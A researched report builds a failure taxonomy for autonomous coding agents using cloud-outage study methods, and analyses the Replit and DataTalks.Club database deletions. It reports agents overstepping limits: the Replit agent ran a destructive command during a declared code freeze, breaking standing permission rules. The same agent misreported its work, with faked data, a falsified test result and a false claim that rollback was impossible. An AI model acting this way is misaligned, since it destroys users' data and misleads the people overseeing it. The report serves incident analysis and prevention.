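# A failure taxonomy for autonomous coding agents, built with the methods of cloud outage research

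## Coding agents, incidents and the terms of failure analysis

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs actions on code, files, shells or infrastructure to finish a software task. Since 2025, such agents have deleted databases, files and cloud infrastructure that their users depended on. A failure taxonomy sorts these failures by what went wrong and why, so that engineers can compare them and prevent some future ones. Researchers who study outages in cloud computing, where companies rent out machines in large data centers, have built such taxonomies for about two decades, and much of their method also applies to agents.

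### The Replit incident

Replit runs an online service where people build applications by describing them in ordinary language, which its users call vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. At first he loved it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) collected posts in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and reported $607.70 in extra charges after three and a half days on one project.

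Lemkin then noticed that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports, and was misreporting the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code. He had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. Standing instructions in the project file replit.md also required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. During the freeze, the agent ran a database command, and the records in production (the live system used by real users) disappeared. SaaStr counted records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies among the losses.

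The command name, `npm run db:push`, comes from the agent's own messages, which heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes from Lemkin's screenshots. According to those messages, the agent ran the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This explanation may be wrong, because a language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the computation behind the action. The order of events is also odd. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either an earlier step had removed the rows or the agent's queries had missed them, and the press accounts do not establish which.

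The accounts also leave unclear what the command did. `npm run` starts whatever script the project has defined under the given name, and no account identifies the tool behind `db:push`. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the code. In Drizzle, a toolkit for this job, the push command compares the structure described in the code with the database's actual structure, then generates and applies instructions to change the database, without first writing them to a file that somebody could review. If the database has a table that the code lacks, those instructions can drop the table and all its rows. One option accepts all such losses in advance. Prisma, which makes a similar toolkit, attributes most data loss by agents to a few commands of this kind.

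The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every version of his was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

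Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on July 20 and called it unacceptable. His reply, most of which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, and a fix that forces the agent to search Replit's documentation, to which it had lacked proper access. He offered Lemkin a refund and, as CPO Magazine reported, promised a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and how the company repaired it. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The doubt was reasonable, since on July 20 Lemkin had complained that nobody can enforce a code freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. SaaStr also accepted some of the blame, because its team had not realized that its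 experiments and live application shared a single database.

According to heise, the app was a demonstration that held real data, and around 100 hours of work were lost. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours of work before the deletion, so the figure may measure the effort Lemkin had put in rather than the work he lost.

### How an agent reaches production

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, with direct access to terminals and file systems. In each turn of the loop, the surrounding program sends the model a text that contains the task, the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of the session so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a shell command. If the model requests a tool,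 the program carries out the request, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next turn.

A code freeze in replit.md enters this loop as more text, so it makes some actions less likely but none impossible. A permission, by contrast, is enforced outside the model. If a session's database account is read-only, a delete command fails no matter how many instructions the model does not follow.

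The credentials a command uses determine which database it acts on. An application usually finds its database through a connection string, an address with a password in it, stored in a variable such as `DATABASE_URL`. Commands that the agent starts can use the same variable. In July 2025, according to heise, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so an ordinary development command with the usual credential reached the live records.

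Replit has since changed the design. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the variable now has one value in the agent's sessions and another in the published application, and the agent can read production data only through a read replica, a copy that it cannot alter. When the user publishes, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to production, after flagging those that could remove data and asking for approval. A bad change can therefore still reach production if a person approves it. Some older applications may still run on a shared database.

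Al Hasan and Biswas see the move from suggestion to execution as the main source of danger, because a wrong command takes effect before anyone has read it, while a developer has to accept a suggestion first.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability research, the branch of engineering that studies whether a system can deliver its service, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An *error* is a state in which part of the system is wrong in a way that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can go unnoticed until it affects the service.

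On Replit, the shared database was a dormant fault. Lemkin worked for days without suffering from it, until the agent's command activated it. The missing rows were the error, and the failure came when the application could no longer supply the records. The incident also contained a second chain. The agent lacked the relevant documentation (fault), it made a false statement about rollback (error), and a user who needed help with recovery got advice that would have stopped him from trying (failure). This second chain destroyed no data, but it could have made a temporary loss permanent.

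A failure can appear long after the error that caused it. In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The configuration was wrong from the first day, but the developer only learned of it six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

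What counts as the fault depends on the system's boundary. If the system is the agent alone, running the command during a freeze is its failure, with a cause somewhere in the model or its instructions. If the system is the whole platform, the agent's failure is one of several faults, along with the shared database. If the system is SaaStr's business, the fault might be the decision to keep real records on a platform the team had known for nine days. All three descriptions are correct, but they lead to different repairs, so an incident record has to state which system it describes.

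### Causes, hazards and near misses

The *root cause* of an incident is the cause that a report or a coder names as the main one. Careful investigation does not reduce the Replit case to a single cause. The live records would have survived if the databases had been separate, and also if the agent had observed the freeze. Asking whether the harm would have happened without each cause does not distinguish between them, so the coder needs a convention. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, choose the cause closest to the agent's decision when a report names several. A convention that favored the cause easiest to fix would select the shared database. Either convention is defensible if the coder states it and applies it to every incident.

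A *contributing factor* is any further condition without which the harm would have been absent or smaller. The agent's missing documentation could qualify if the false advice delayed the recovery, since the harm might then have been smaller without it. Al Hasan and Biswas give contributing factors a separate field, so they stay on record when an analyst chooses a main label.

In this report, a *hazard* is a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful. Altering a database's structure is routine in development, but the shared database made it dangerous. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor of AI incidents, instead uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

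An *incident* requires that an agent's action harmed a real party or system. A failure that researchers or a test cause without harming anyone is a *demonstrated failure*. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 487 public records. It counts the Replit deletion as realized harm. It counts a crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data as a demonstration, because no source documented harm to a customer.

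In a *near miss*, the agent took or began a harmful kind of action but no harm followed. The second broken freeze on Replit fits this description, since Lemkin reported no further loss after it. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a hazard without anyone being harmed, but few are reported publicly. Of the 92 records in which Kumar and colleagues found a safety failure without any attacker, 87 involved real harm. It is much more likely that people do not write up the accidents they escaped than that agents seldom come close to an accident without having one.

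### Lists of categories and coding schemes

One incident involving one database proves little about agents in general, but classifying many incidents can show which causes recur. Al Hasan and Biswas classified 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub and found that over 65% arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration, when developers might be less careful. A taxonomy also helps in choosing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case in the suite depends on an attacker. A company that relied on it alone would never test for an accident like Lemkin's. Comparing agents with one another also requires labels that mean the same thing in every record and data on how much each agent was used.

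A list of categories is not enough by itself to analyse a failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* classifies the Replit deletion under "Lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the responsible entity and the outcome as unintentional. These machine-assigned labels are correct, but they would apply equally well to a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word. They omit the shared database, the credential and the false advice about recovery. The machine-written OECD entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is worse because it records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had reported a successful rollback.

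A coding scheme adds decision rules to the categories, and its written form is a *codebook*. One rule might be to call a loss permanent only if a source reports that recovery failed. A codebook also needs rules for sources that disagree. For example, SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters with the code freeze, while The Register quotes the same remark right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. Anyone who studies how agents treat prohibitions needs to know whether the agent overrode eleven instructions about the freeze or about fake data. The rules should specify which source prevails and when to enter "unknown". Kumar and colleagues have an explicit value for what a source does not establish.

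Researchers can also test rules by giving them to several people and comparing the results. Al Hasan and Biswas trained two annotators on 100 reports, then had them label sets of 30 and 39 independently. Agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.93 and 1.00. Scores this high show that people can apply the rules consistently, but the categories themselves could still be wrong.

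### Cloud outages as a model

Cloud outages are a useful model for coding agent failures because the two settings are similar. A cloud service has many layers that no single person understands completely, and its operators hold credentials that let one command remove a great deal. An agent with a shell and a production password is in much the same position. Cloud companies have also published reports on their outages, and researchers have classified hundreds of them, learning how to count events, how to handle several causes at once and how far to trust a company's own account.

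The comparison is weaker on the quality of the evidence. Engineers writing a cloud postmortem can usually consult the logs, but outsiders studying the Replit incident cannot, and work largely from a customer's posts and screenshots and a short reply from the chief executive. The AI Incident Database lists five reports of the incident, all from news outlets. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and had to correct 76.

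The main difference, though, is the agent's decision. A script that deletes the wrong directory will do so again under the same conditions, but a model given the same task in the same environment may run the destructive command in one session and stop to ask in the next. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident, current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions. A single rerun therefore can't confirm or refute a reported cause, and "the shared database caused the deletion" has to mean that the shared database made a deletion more likely.

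Human operators also vary, and cloud researchers have long coped with human error, but they cannot put the same engineer, in the same condition, through the same incident thirty times. Researchers can do this with an agent. Its variation makes a single replay unreliable, but they can study that variation by repeating the replay many times.

The experiment is limited because models change. According to heise, Lemkin's session apparently ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which he was using instead of the larger Opus 4 for reasons of cost and performance. Wang and colleagues tested models that were current in 2026, so their result concerns successors of the system that failed. Separating the development and live databases protects live records whichever model is working in development. An improvement in one model's behavior, however, has to be checked again in the next version, and nobody can start that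 check from a record that omits the version.

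## How cloud outage studies collect and classify failures

Some researchers study cloud outages through news stories and published postmortems, and others use a company's own records. Their results differ widely. Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of three services in a 2003 study, but it made up only 4% of the known causes in a 2016 study. Much of the difference comes from which events researchers collect and how they label them, and anyone who studies coding agents has to make the same decisions.

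### A dataset built from search results

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) reports the Cloud Outage Study, which covers 32 popular internet services from January 2009 to December 2015. The services include Gmail, WhatsApp, Netflix and Amazon's EC2, which rents out computing power. For every service and month, the researchers searched engines such as Google and Bing for the service's name, the word "outage", the month and the year, and read the first 30 results. That makes up to 2,688 combinations of service and month, and about 80,000 results. They found 1,247 different links describing 597 unplanned outages.

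With the fixed query, every service gets the same search effort. Another team could repeat the procedure, but search engines will not return the same pages years later.

The study counted an outage if it was publicly reported and made all or part of a service unavailable to all or a significant number of its users. Problems with logging in, paying or searching counted, but problems with changing a profile picture did not. The study also counted data loss, and delays that caused users to lose productive work. Because it covers only publicly reported outages, the study cannot show how many went unreported.

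Outage reports follow no standard format, so the researchers extracted the facts by hand. One article might give the duration and another the cause, so they read an average of two sources per outage and sometimes as many as twelve. They recorded the downtime and the other services affected, then added tags from lists of 13 causes, six impacts and eight fixes, plus "unknown" for causes and fixes. At least four authors reviewed each outage, and the team published the whole database, with 3,249 tags. They did not report kappa or any other measure of coder agreement. Repeated review probably removed many mistakes, but readers cannot tell which categories the reviewers found hard to separate.

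### Several tags, but none without evidence

Gunawi and colleagues added a tag only when a source gave concrete evidence for it. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", for example, the researchers used only the configuration tag, not "human" or "bugs", because an operator might have entered a wrong value or a software bug might have corrupted a correct one. They applied the bugs tag only to reports that explicitly mentioned bugs or software errors, so they warned that the real share of bugs could be higher than their figure.

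Under the rule against guessing, a vague postmortem produces few tags, so the causes that companies describe vaguely look rare. But if coders guessed, nobody could later separate their guesses from the facts. In a study of agent incidents, the rule would stop coders from recording the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" as a cause.

An outage could also carry several cause tags. Gunawi and colleagues illustrate this with a 2014 outage of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, that has four tags: upgrade, configuration, human and bugs. The outage happened during an upgrade. Staff had earlier tested a configuration switch on the servers for table storage, which holds structured records. An operator then mistakenly enabled the switch for blob storage, which holds files and other unstructured data. The change went out across the entire infrastructure and exposed bugs in the blob servers.

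A single label would have hidden three of these conditions, each of which suggests a different repair. Microsoft could release upgrades in stages, check that a switch is applied only where staff have tested it, change the operator's procedure or fix the bugs. Even four tags may be too few, because Gunawi and colleagues, discussing overload, cite the same postmortem for many virtual machines that rebooted at once and overwhelmed the storage holding their images. That would justify a "load" tag. The tags also don't preserve the order of events, so a researcher who wants to know how one condition led to another still needs the written account.

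### What the percentages count

The researchers found no cause for 355 of the 597 outages. The other 242 received a total of 340 cause tags. The published percentages are shares of those tags, although the paper's text sometimes presents them as shares of outages. The table gives both shares for the nine most common causes.

| Cause | Outages with this tag | Share of 340 cause tags | Share of 242 outages with a known cause |
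|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% |
| Bugs | 51 | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% |
| Load | 31 | 9% | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 6% | 9% |
| Security | 17 | 5% | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 4% | 6% |

The unexplained outages matter more than the choice of denominator. Even if the tags on the 242 explained outages are complete, human error could have contributed to anywhere from 14 (2%) to 369 (62%) of the 597 outages. The percentages describe all outages only if the unexplained ones resemble the explained ones, and nothing in the data supports that assumption. Companies may well find it easier to explain a lightning strike than an employee's mistake. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) describes some cloud providers as disarmingly open about their failures, but reports that providers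 more commonly offer little or no commentary.

Gunawi and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that headline news contains few false alarms, 69% of the outages had a reported duration, and long postmortems explain how a problem passed through several layers of software. They acknowledge that small, short outages often go unreported and that popular services attract more headlines. Only 40% of the outage descriptions reveal a cause, and only 24% reveal a fix.

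The study's argument about false alarms is convincing evidence that a reported outage happened, but less convincing about the cause, which a reporter can easily get wrong. The bias toward popular and open companies also makes it unsafe to rank services by their outage counts. The study counted 23 outages a year for one social network, mostly because the company announced them in its own press releases. The researchers hid service names in their numerical results and told readers not to conclude that one service was better than another.

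The collection method and tagging rules are easier to apply to agents than the list of impacts. Full outages made up 59% of the cloud impacts and data loss only 2%, whereas the agent incidents that have drawn the most attention are deletions.

### Records from inside three services

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) uses internal records from three internet services. The paper calls them Online, Content and ReadMostly because the researchers had promised confidentiality. Online and Content gave the researchers access to their databases of technical problems, and ReadMostly supplied the postmortems it wrote after major failures.

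Records of this kind include failures that users never noticed. Online logged 296 component failures in seven months, which led to 40 service failures. Content logged 205 in three months, which led to 56. Spare machines and duplicate data hid most of the others. Hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors among component failures, but operator error was the leading cause of service failures at both Online and Content, because redundancy seldom helps when an operator makes a mistake in a configuration file that the entire service uses. At ReadMostly, network problems caused 76% of service failures. The leading cause in the same records therefore depends on whether researchers count component failures or service failures, and a study based on news reports can count only service failures.

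Oppenheimer and colleagues read the operators' notes for every problem and classified the problems themselves. They had expected to get their numbers with a few database queries, but operators had often filled in the forms incorrectly, so the fields for the cause, the times and the effect on customers contradicted the operators' own notes.

Oppenheimer and colleagues gave each service failure one cause, the first component that failed, and they counted operators as components. Jim Gray, whose 1986 study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers inspired theirs, had blamed the last component in the chain of failures. Under their rule, the cause of the 2014 Azure outage would be the operator, while under Gray's it would probably be the software on the blob servers. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the difference mattered little for their data, in which nearly all chains had only one or two links.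 In Gray's data, 20% of the chains had three or more.

Some cases remained hard to classify even with full access. At one of the services, an operator reinstalled a machine that held a copy of a database, not knowing that a disk failure earlier that day had destroyed the original. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, so the data was lost. The researchers recorded this as an operator error but called it understandable. Their category does not distinguish operators who ignore a warning from those who never receive one, although only the latter need better information.

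### Three studies at Microsoft

Later studies at Microsoft had more incidents to work with. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, covers all 112 severe Azure incidents between March and September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug, according to a summary of the same title by acolyer (2019). Bugs caused about 40% of all severe incidents in that period, so there were around 280 in total.

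Faulty error handling made up 31% of the bugs. Another 21% involved data formats, for example when one team changed the structure of a database table and another team's program still expected the old one. Timing problems made up 13%. The researchers included only incidents caused by bugs, so these shares don't show how often operator mistakes or power failures cause incidents.

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, after dropping about 35% of the original pool for lack of a complete postmortem. They coded each incident for its cause, the steps that restored the service, failures of detection, delays in mitigation, opportunities for automation and lessons. Satarin (2023) lists the results in slides for a talk on the study. The table ranks causes and mitigations separately, so a cause and a mitigation in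 the same row are not a matched pair.

| Cause | Share | Mitigation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | Rollback to an earlier version | 22.4% |
| Failure of a dependency | 16.4% | Infrastructure change | 21.1% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | External fix | 15.8% |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | Ad hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Database or network | 10.5% | Code fix | 7.9% |
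| Authentication failure | 4.6% | Transient problem | 7.9% |

Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 21% of all incidents by fixing code or configuration. Engineers can usually restore service faster by rolling back to the last working version and looking for the bug afterwards. The repair is therefore weak evidence about the cause, so a codebook should record the two in separate fields.

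Monitoring worked as intended in 52% of the incidents. In 17%, the service had no monitor for the problem or did not collect the necessary data. Even with complete postmortems, the coders could not determine a lesson for 37.5% of the incidents, or a reason for delayed mitigation for 27.6%.

Separate fields also let the researchers look for combinations. Engineers resolved 47% of configuration bugs with a rollback and 21% with a configuration fix, from which Ghosh and colleagues inferred that many of these bugs came from recent changes. The inference is sensible, but only 19 of the 152 incidents were configuration bugs, so the percentages represent nine incidents and four. Another finding, that dependency failures accounted for 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not detect, is based on about three incidents out of seven. Researchers who divided a collection of agent incidents by cause,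 product and outcome would also be left with small counts.

The cause shares in the Teams study add up to 100%, so the study assigned each incident exactly one cause. Dogga, Bansal and colleagues show how many contributing factors this leaves out in *AutoARTS*, which shares two authors with the Teams study. Over about two years, a team of two to four people read the reports on 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 Azure services, asked the responsible engineers when something was unclear, and recorded every contributing factor they found. The average incident had about 3.6 factors, and more than 75% had more than one.

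In one of these incidents, a single customer sent 60 times the load a service could handle. The engineer who wrote the report gave it one label, for exceeding a load threshold. Dogga and colleagues also found that neither side limited the rate of requests, that failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and that no automatic check detected the early symptoms. The team responsible could not read its measurements during the outage because they were stored with the failed service. Microsoft could have prevented the outage by fixing how failed requests were handled, even if the customer had sent the same load, but someone who saw only the load label would not have learned this.

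Dogga and colleagues also examined 1,241 reports that engineers had already labeled and found that 29% of the labels were wrong. In a sample of about 1.7 million analyses, engineers had chosen "Other" for around 20%. Access to internal records evidently does not guarantee good labels. The researchers' own taxonomy has 346 detailed categories, but they still had to add a new one after about 20 incidents in the latest quarter they studied.

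### Why the shares differ

The leading cause in the Microsoft studies depends on how each study defines a cause. In the Teams study, poor detection has a separate field, and code bugs are the most common cause. Dogga and colleagues treat poor detection as a contributing factor, and it is the most common one, at 61% of incidents. Both approaches are reasonable, because a missing alarm does not start an incident but can turn a small problem into a large one.

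Studies also draw the line between code and configuration in different places. The Azure bug study and the Teams study both give a figure of about 40% for bugs, but the Teams figure includes configuration bugs, which account for 12.5 percentage points. The Azure study found very few errors in configuration files, which Liu and colleagues attributed to Microsoft's tools catching most of them before release. However, its bugs include wrong constants written into the program, which made up 7% of the total. Some of these constants were configuration values, and other researchers might well classify these bugs as configuration errors.

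The share of failures attributed to human error varies most across studies. Gray attributed 42% of Tandem's failures to operators in 1986, and Oppenheimer and colleagues found similar percentages at Online and Content, two of the three services in their 2003 study. Gunawi and colleagues found 4% in their Cloud Outage Study and saw the decline as partly good news. Some of the decline may be real, but the studies also counted human error differently. More than half of the operator errors at each of the three services in the 2003 study were configuration errors, which have their own tag in the Cloud Outage Study. Nine of the 14 outages tagged as human error there also have the configuration tag. If a company described an operator's mistake only as a configuration problem, the outage did not receive the human error tag.

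The published tag counts allow a rough correction. In the Cloud Outage Study, 39 outages have the human tag, the configuration tag or both, which is 16% of those with a known cause. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that operators made most of their errors while changing the system, for instance by upgrading software. If every outage with the upgrade tag is also counted, the share rises to about 35%, not far below the older figures. This is an upper limit, since many upgrades fail through no fault of the operator, but category definitions could account for most of the apparent decline.

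A broad definition of human error can also raise its reported share. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, quotes an estimate that human error causes 85% of data center outages. An estimate that high presumably includes poor procedures and faulty preparation as well as operators' slips. Dogga and colleagues group human errors with flawed or missing procedures, and that category covers 18% of their incidents. None of these numbers can serve as a baseline rate of human error for judging agents.

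### Errors that move into scripts

Human error may have declined partly because errors have moved into automation. Gunawi and colleagues observed this shift as automation reduced the number of steps people carry out by hand. In one of their cases, which Dropbox described in a January 2014 postmortem, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled several live machines that held active data. An engineer doing the work by hand might have noticed the mistake after wiping one machine, but the script repeated it on every machine it selected.

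Somebody wrote that script, and perhaps somebody else approved it, so the outage still began with a human mistake, but the Cloud Outage Study discusses it under upgrades and bugs. As companies automate more of their operations, a study with these categories will record fewer human errors and more bugs, even if people make as many mistakes as before. However, the evidence for this shift comes from individual cases. Gunawi and colleagues did not count how many of the bugs they recorded were in automation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

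A coding agent fits these categories even less well, because it is software but chooses its own commands, as an operator does. If an agent mistakenly deletes something, one researcher could label the failure a bug, another could label it an operator error, and a third could blame the person who gave the agent its credentials. A classification scheme can avoid this disagreement by recording who or what acted separately from what went wrong. Researchers could then compare mistaken deletions by engineers, scripts and agents as the same kind of error.

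### Public records since 2016

Gunawi and colleagues also considered status pages, where companies announce problems, and sites such as Downdetector, which collect user complaints, but used neither because these sources rarely explain causes. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected both to compare what companies and users report. They also collected player counts for online games, in which a sudden drop can reveal a failure that nobody announced.

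Companies and users agreed mainly on the large failures. In the year the researchers compared, user complaints coincided with four of the five major failures announced by GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and with two of the four announced by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many smaller announced problems had no matching complaints. Users miss some failures because of the time of day. When GitHub failed in July 2020, its staff began investigating at 4:06 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States, and users complained only as they started work. Companies also rated most failures as minor, while the number of complaints suggested medium severity.

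Talluri and colleagues used three language models to extract information from thousands of differently worded reports, and settled each answer by a vote among the models. They first tested the models against their own reading of 1–3% of each provider's reports, and used the models for a field only if accuracy exceeded 70%. That threshold allows almost three errors in ten answers. It may be good enough for sorting services into broad groups, but it is weak for identifying causes. The researchers identified causes by hand, for a single year of reports.

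Talluri and colleagues left AWS out of their analysis of causes because it gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. They also excluded 122 events, or 45.69%, for which the operator gave no cause. Among the remaining failures at Azure and Google Cloud, configuration errors were the most common cause, ahead of overload and network problems. Configuration ranked only fourth in the Cloud Outage Study, but Talluri and colleagues had no category for upgrades, so they had to classify a faulty change as configuration, code or maintenance. The higher rank may therefore reflect the categories as much as any change in the systems.

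In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset to test how well language models can infer the cause of an outage from its early description. They considered nine companies and services and rejected three because most of their reports lacked detail. They also rejected AWS because it had only 17 reports, though these were thorough. The final dataset has 950 reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and the software company Atlassian. Of these, 911 include a cause and 832 include a mitigation.

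The cause is known in 96% of the reports in Tran and colleagues' dataset, compared with 40% in the Cloud Outage Study. The difference is mostly due to selection, because Tran and colleagues removed reports without a cause or a mitigation, though evidently not all of them. The dataset is suitable for testing models on explained outages, but using it to estimate how often companies explain their outages would give a figure that is far too high.

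Two annotators independently marked which parts of each report gave the summary, the cause and the mitigation. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 to 0.91 for Azure and the two Google services, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supply 60% of the reports. These scores measure only whether the annotators marked the same passages, which is easier than agreeing on a category.

A passage marked as the cause can explain very little. In April 2022, an outage delayed Gmail messages around the world. The recorded cause is that Google's engineers often change configurations to improve performance, and one such change affected how Gmail manages traffic. This supports a configuration tag under the evidence rule of Gunawi and colleagues, but it doesn't include which setting the engineers changed, whether the value was a mistake, or why no test caught it.

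## Configuration errors and actions on the wrong target

A configuration is a set of values that a program reads from outside its code, such as addresses, limits, on/off settings and passwords. Operators can change these values without changing the program, often on many machines at once. An outage can result from a wrong value, a valid value that conflicts with another part of the system, or a file that software has corrupted. Coding agents also use these files and values to work out which system they are acting on, which adds the risk that they will act on the wrong one.

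### Configuration errors in the cloud

The Azure outage of 2014 came from a wrong configuration value. A switch tested only for table storage was on for blob storage. According to Microsoft's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas*, the code behind the switch had run well for several weeks on table storage in part of production, so the engineer responsible thought it low-risk to skip the usual staged release. Some blob storage servers entered an infinite loop. Microsoft reversed the change within 30 minutes, but servers stuck in the loop could not accept the corrected value and needed a restart.

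A value can also be valid and still conflict with another subsystem. In September 2010, as Gunawi and colleagues describe, Facebook made a correct change to a server setting, but every client machine treated the new value as invalid and queried the database again, which overwhelmed it. A value that was once right can also become wrong when the system around it changes. Another service added servers and network capacity, but nobody raised the load limit in the "safety valve" that protected its network. Checking each value on its own would miss both errors.

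In the third type, software corrupts the configuration. On November 18, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, changed the permissions on a database. A query that had listed only the default database's columns then also returned duplicates from the underlying databases, as InfoQ (2025) explains. Cloudflare traced the outage to a file used for detecting bots, which had doubled in size because of these duplicates. Cloudflare's traffic-handling software reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. The failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

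The Cloudflare outage would also fit the second type, since the permission change was valid but conflicted with an assumption in the query. A coder who classifies the first change would record a conflict, while one who classifies the file that the failing software read would record corruption. Classifying what the failing software read is easier to apply to agents, because it starts from the value that the harmful command used.

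### How an agent gets the wrong target

A database command often takes its target from a variable such as `DATABASE_URL`. A file command starts from the current folder, and an infrastructure tool reads a record of what it built earlier. The agent infers from file names, variables and records whether it is working on a test copy or on production. If it infers wrongly, a command that would be correct in one environment can destroy data in another. Wang and colleagues use the label *wrong target* when an agent's action caused harm because it used the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit.

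Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that wiped a production database while working in a worktree, an additional working copy of a code repository. The agent got the database's address from `.env`, a file that holds a project's variables. It had not searched for production credentials, and Wisp concluded that without that file the same command would have reached a harmless local database. An agent can also misidentify what a file path points to. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

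### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the infrastructure behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs courses in data and machine learning engineering. The deleted infrastructure included a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata. He already knew Terraform, the tool involved, and Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he covers it in his own curriculum.

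Terraform creates and removes cloud resources according to written descriptions, and it records the resources it manages in a *state file*. `terraform apply` creates any resource that is in the descriptions but not in the state file. `terraform destroy` removes every resource listed in the state file.

Grigorev wanted to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing, and `terraform apply` began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

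Grigorev asked Claude to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed Claude to the archive to compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the archive, and Grigorev did not notice that the old state file had replaced the current one. Claude then said it could not continue as before and would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it proceed. The state file now listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform. Amazon restored the database a day later.

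Nobody can inspect the agent's belief directly, so the best available substitute is the assumption that would have made its command correct, which here is that the state file listed only the duplicates. Claude's stated reason and the request it had received both fit this assumption. The evidence against it was the archive, which Grigorev had supplied as a record of the older resources and Claude had unpacked. Claude could have checked by running `terraform state list`, which prints the contents of the state file, or `terraform plan -destroy`, which previews a deletion. Either would have shown the production database. Terraform normally shows such a preview and asks for confirmation before it destroys anything, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

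Several of Grigorev's choices made the error possible. He combined two projects in one setup, kept the state file on a single computer and let the agent run destructive commands. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

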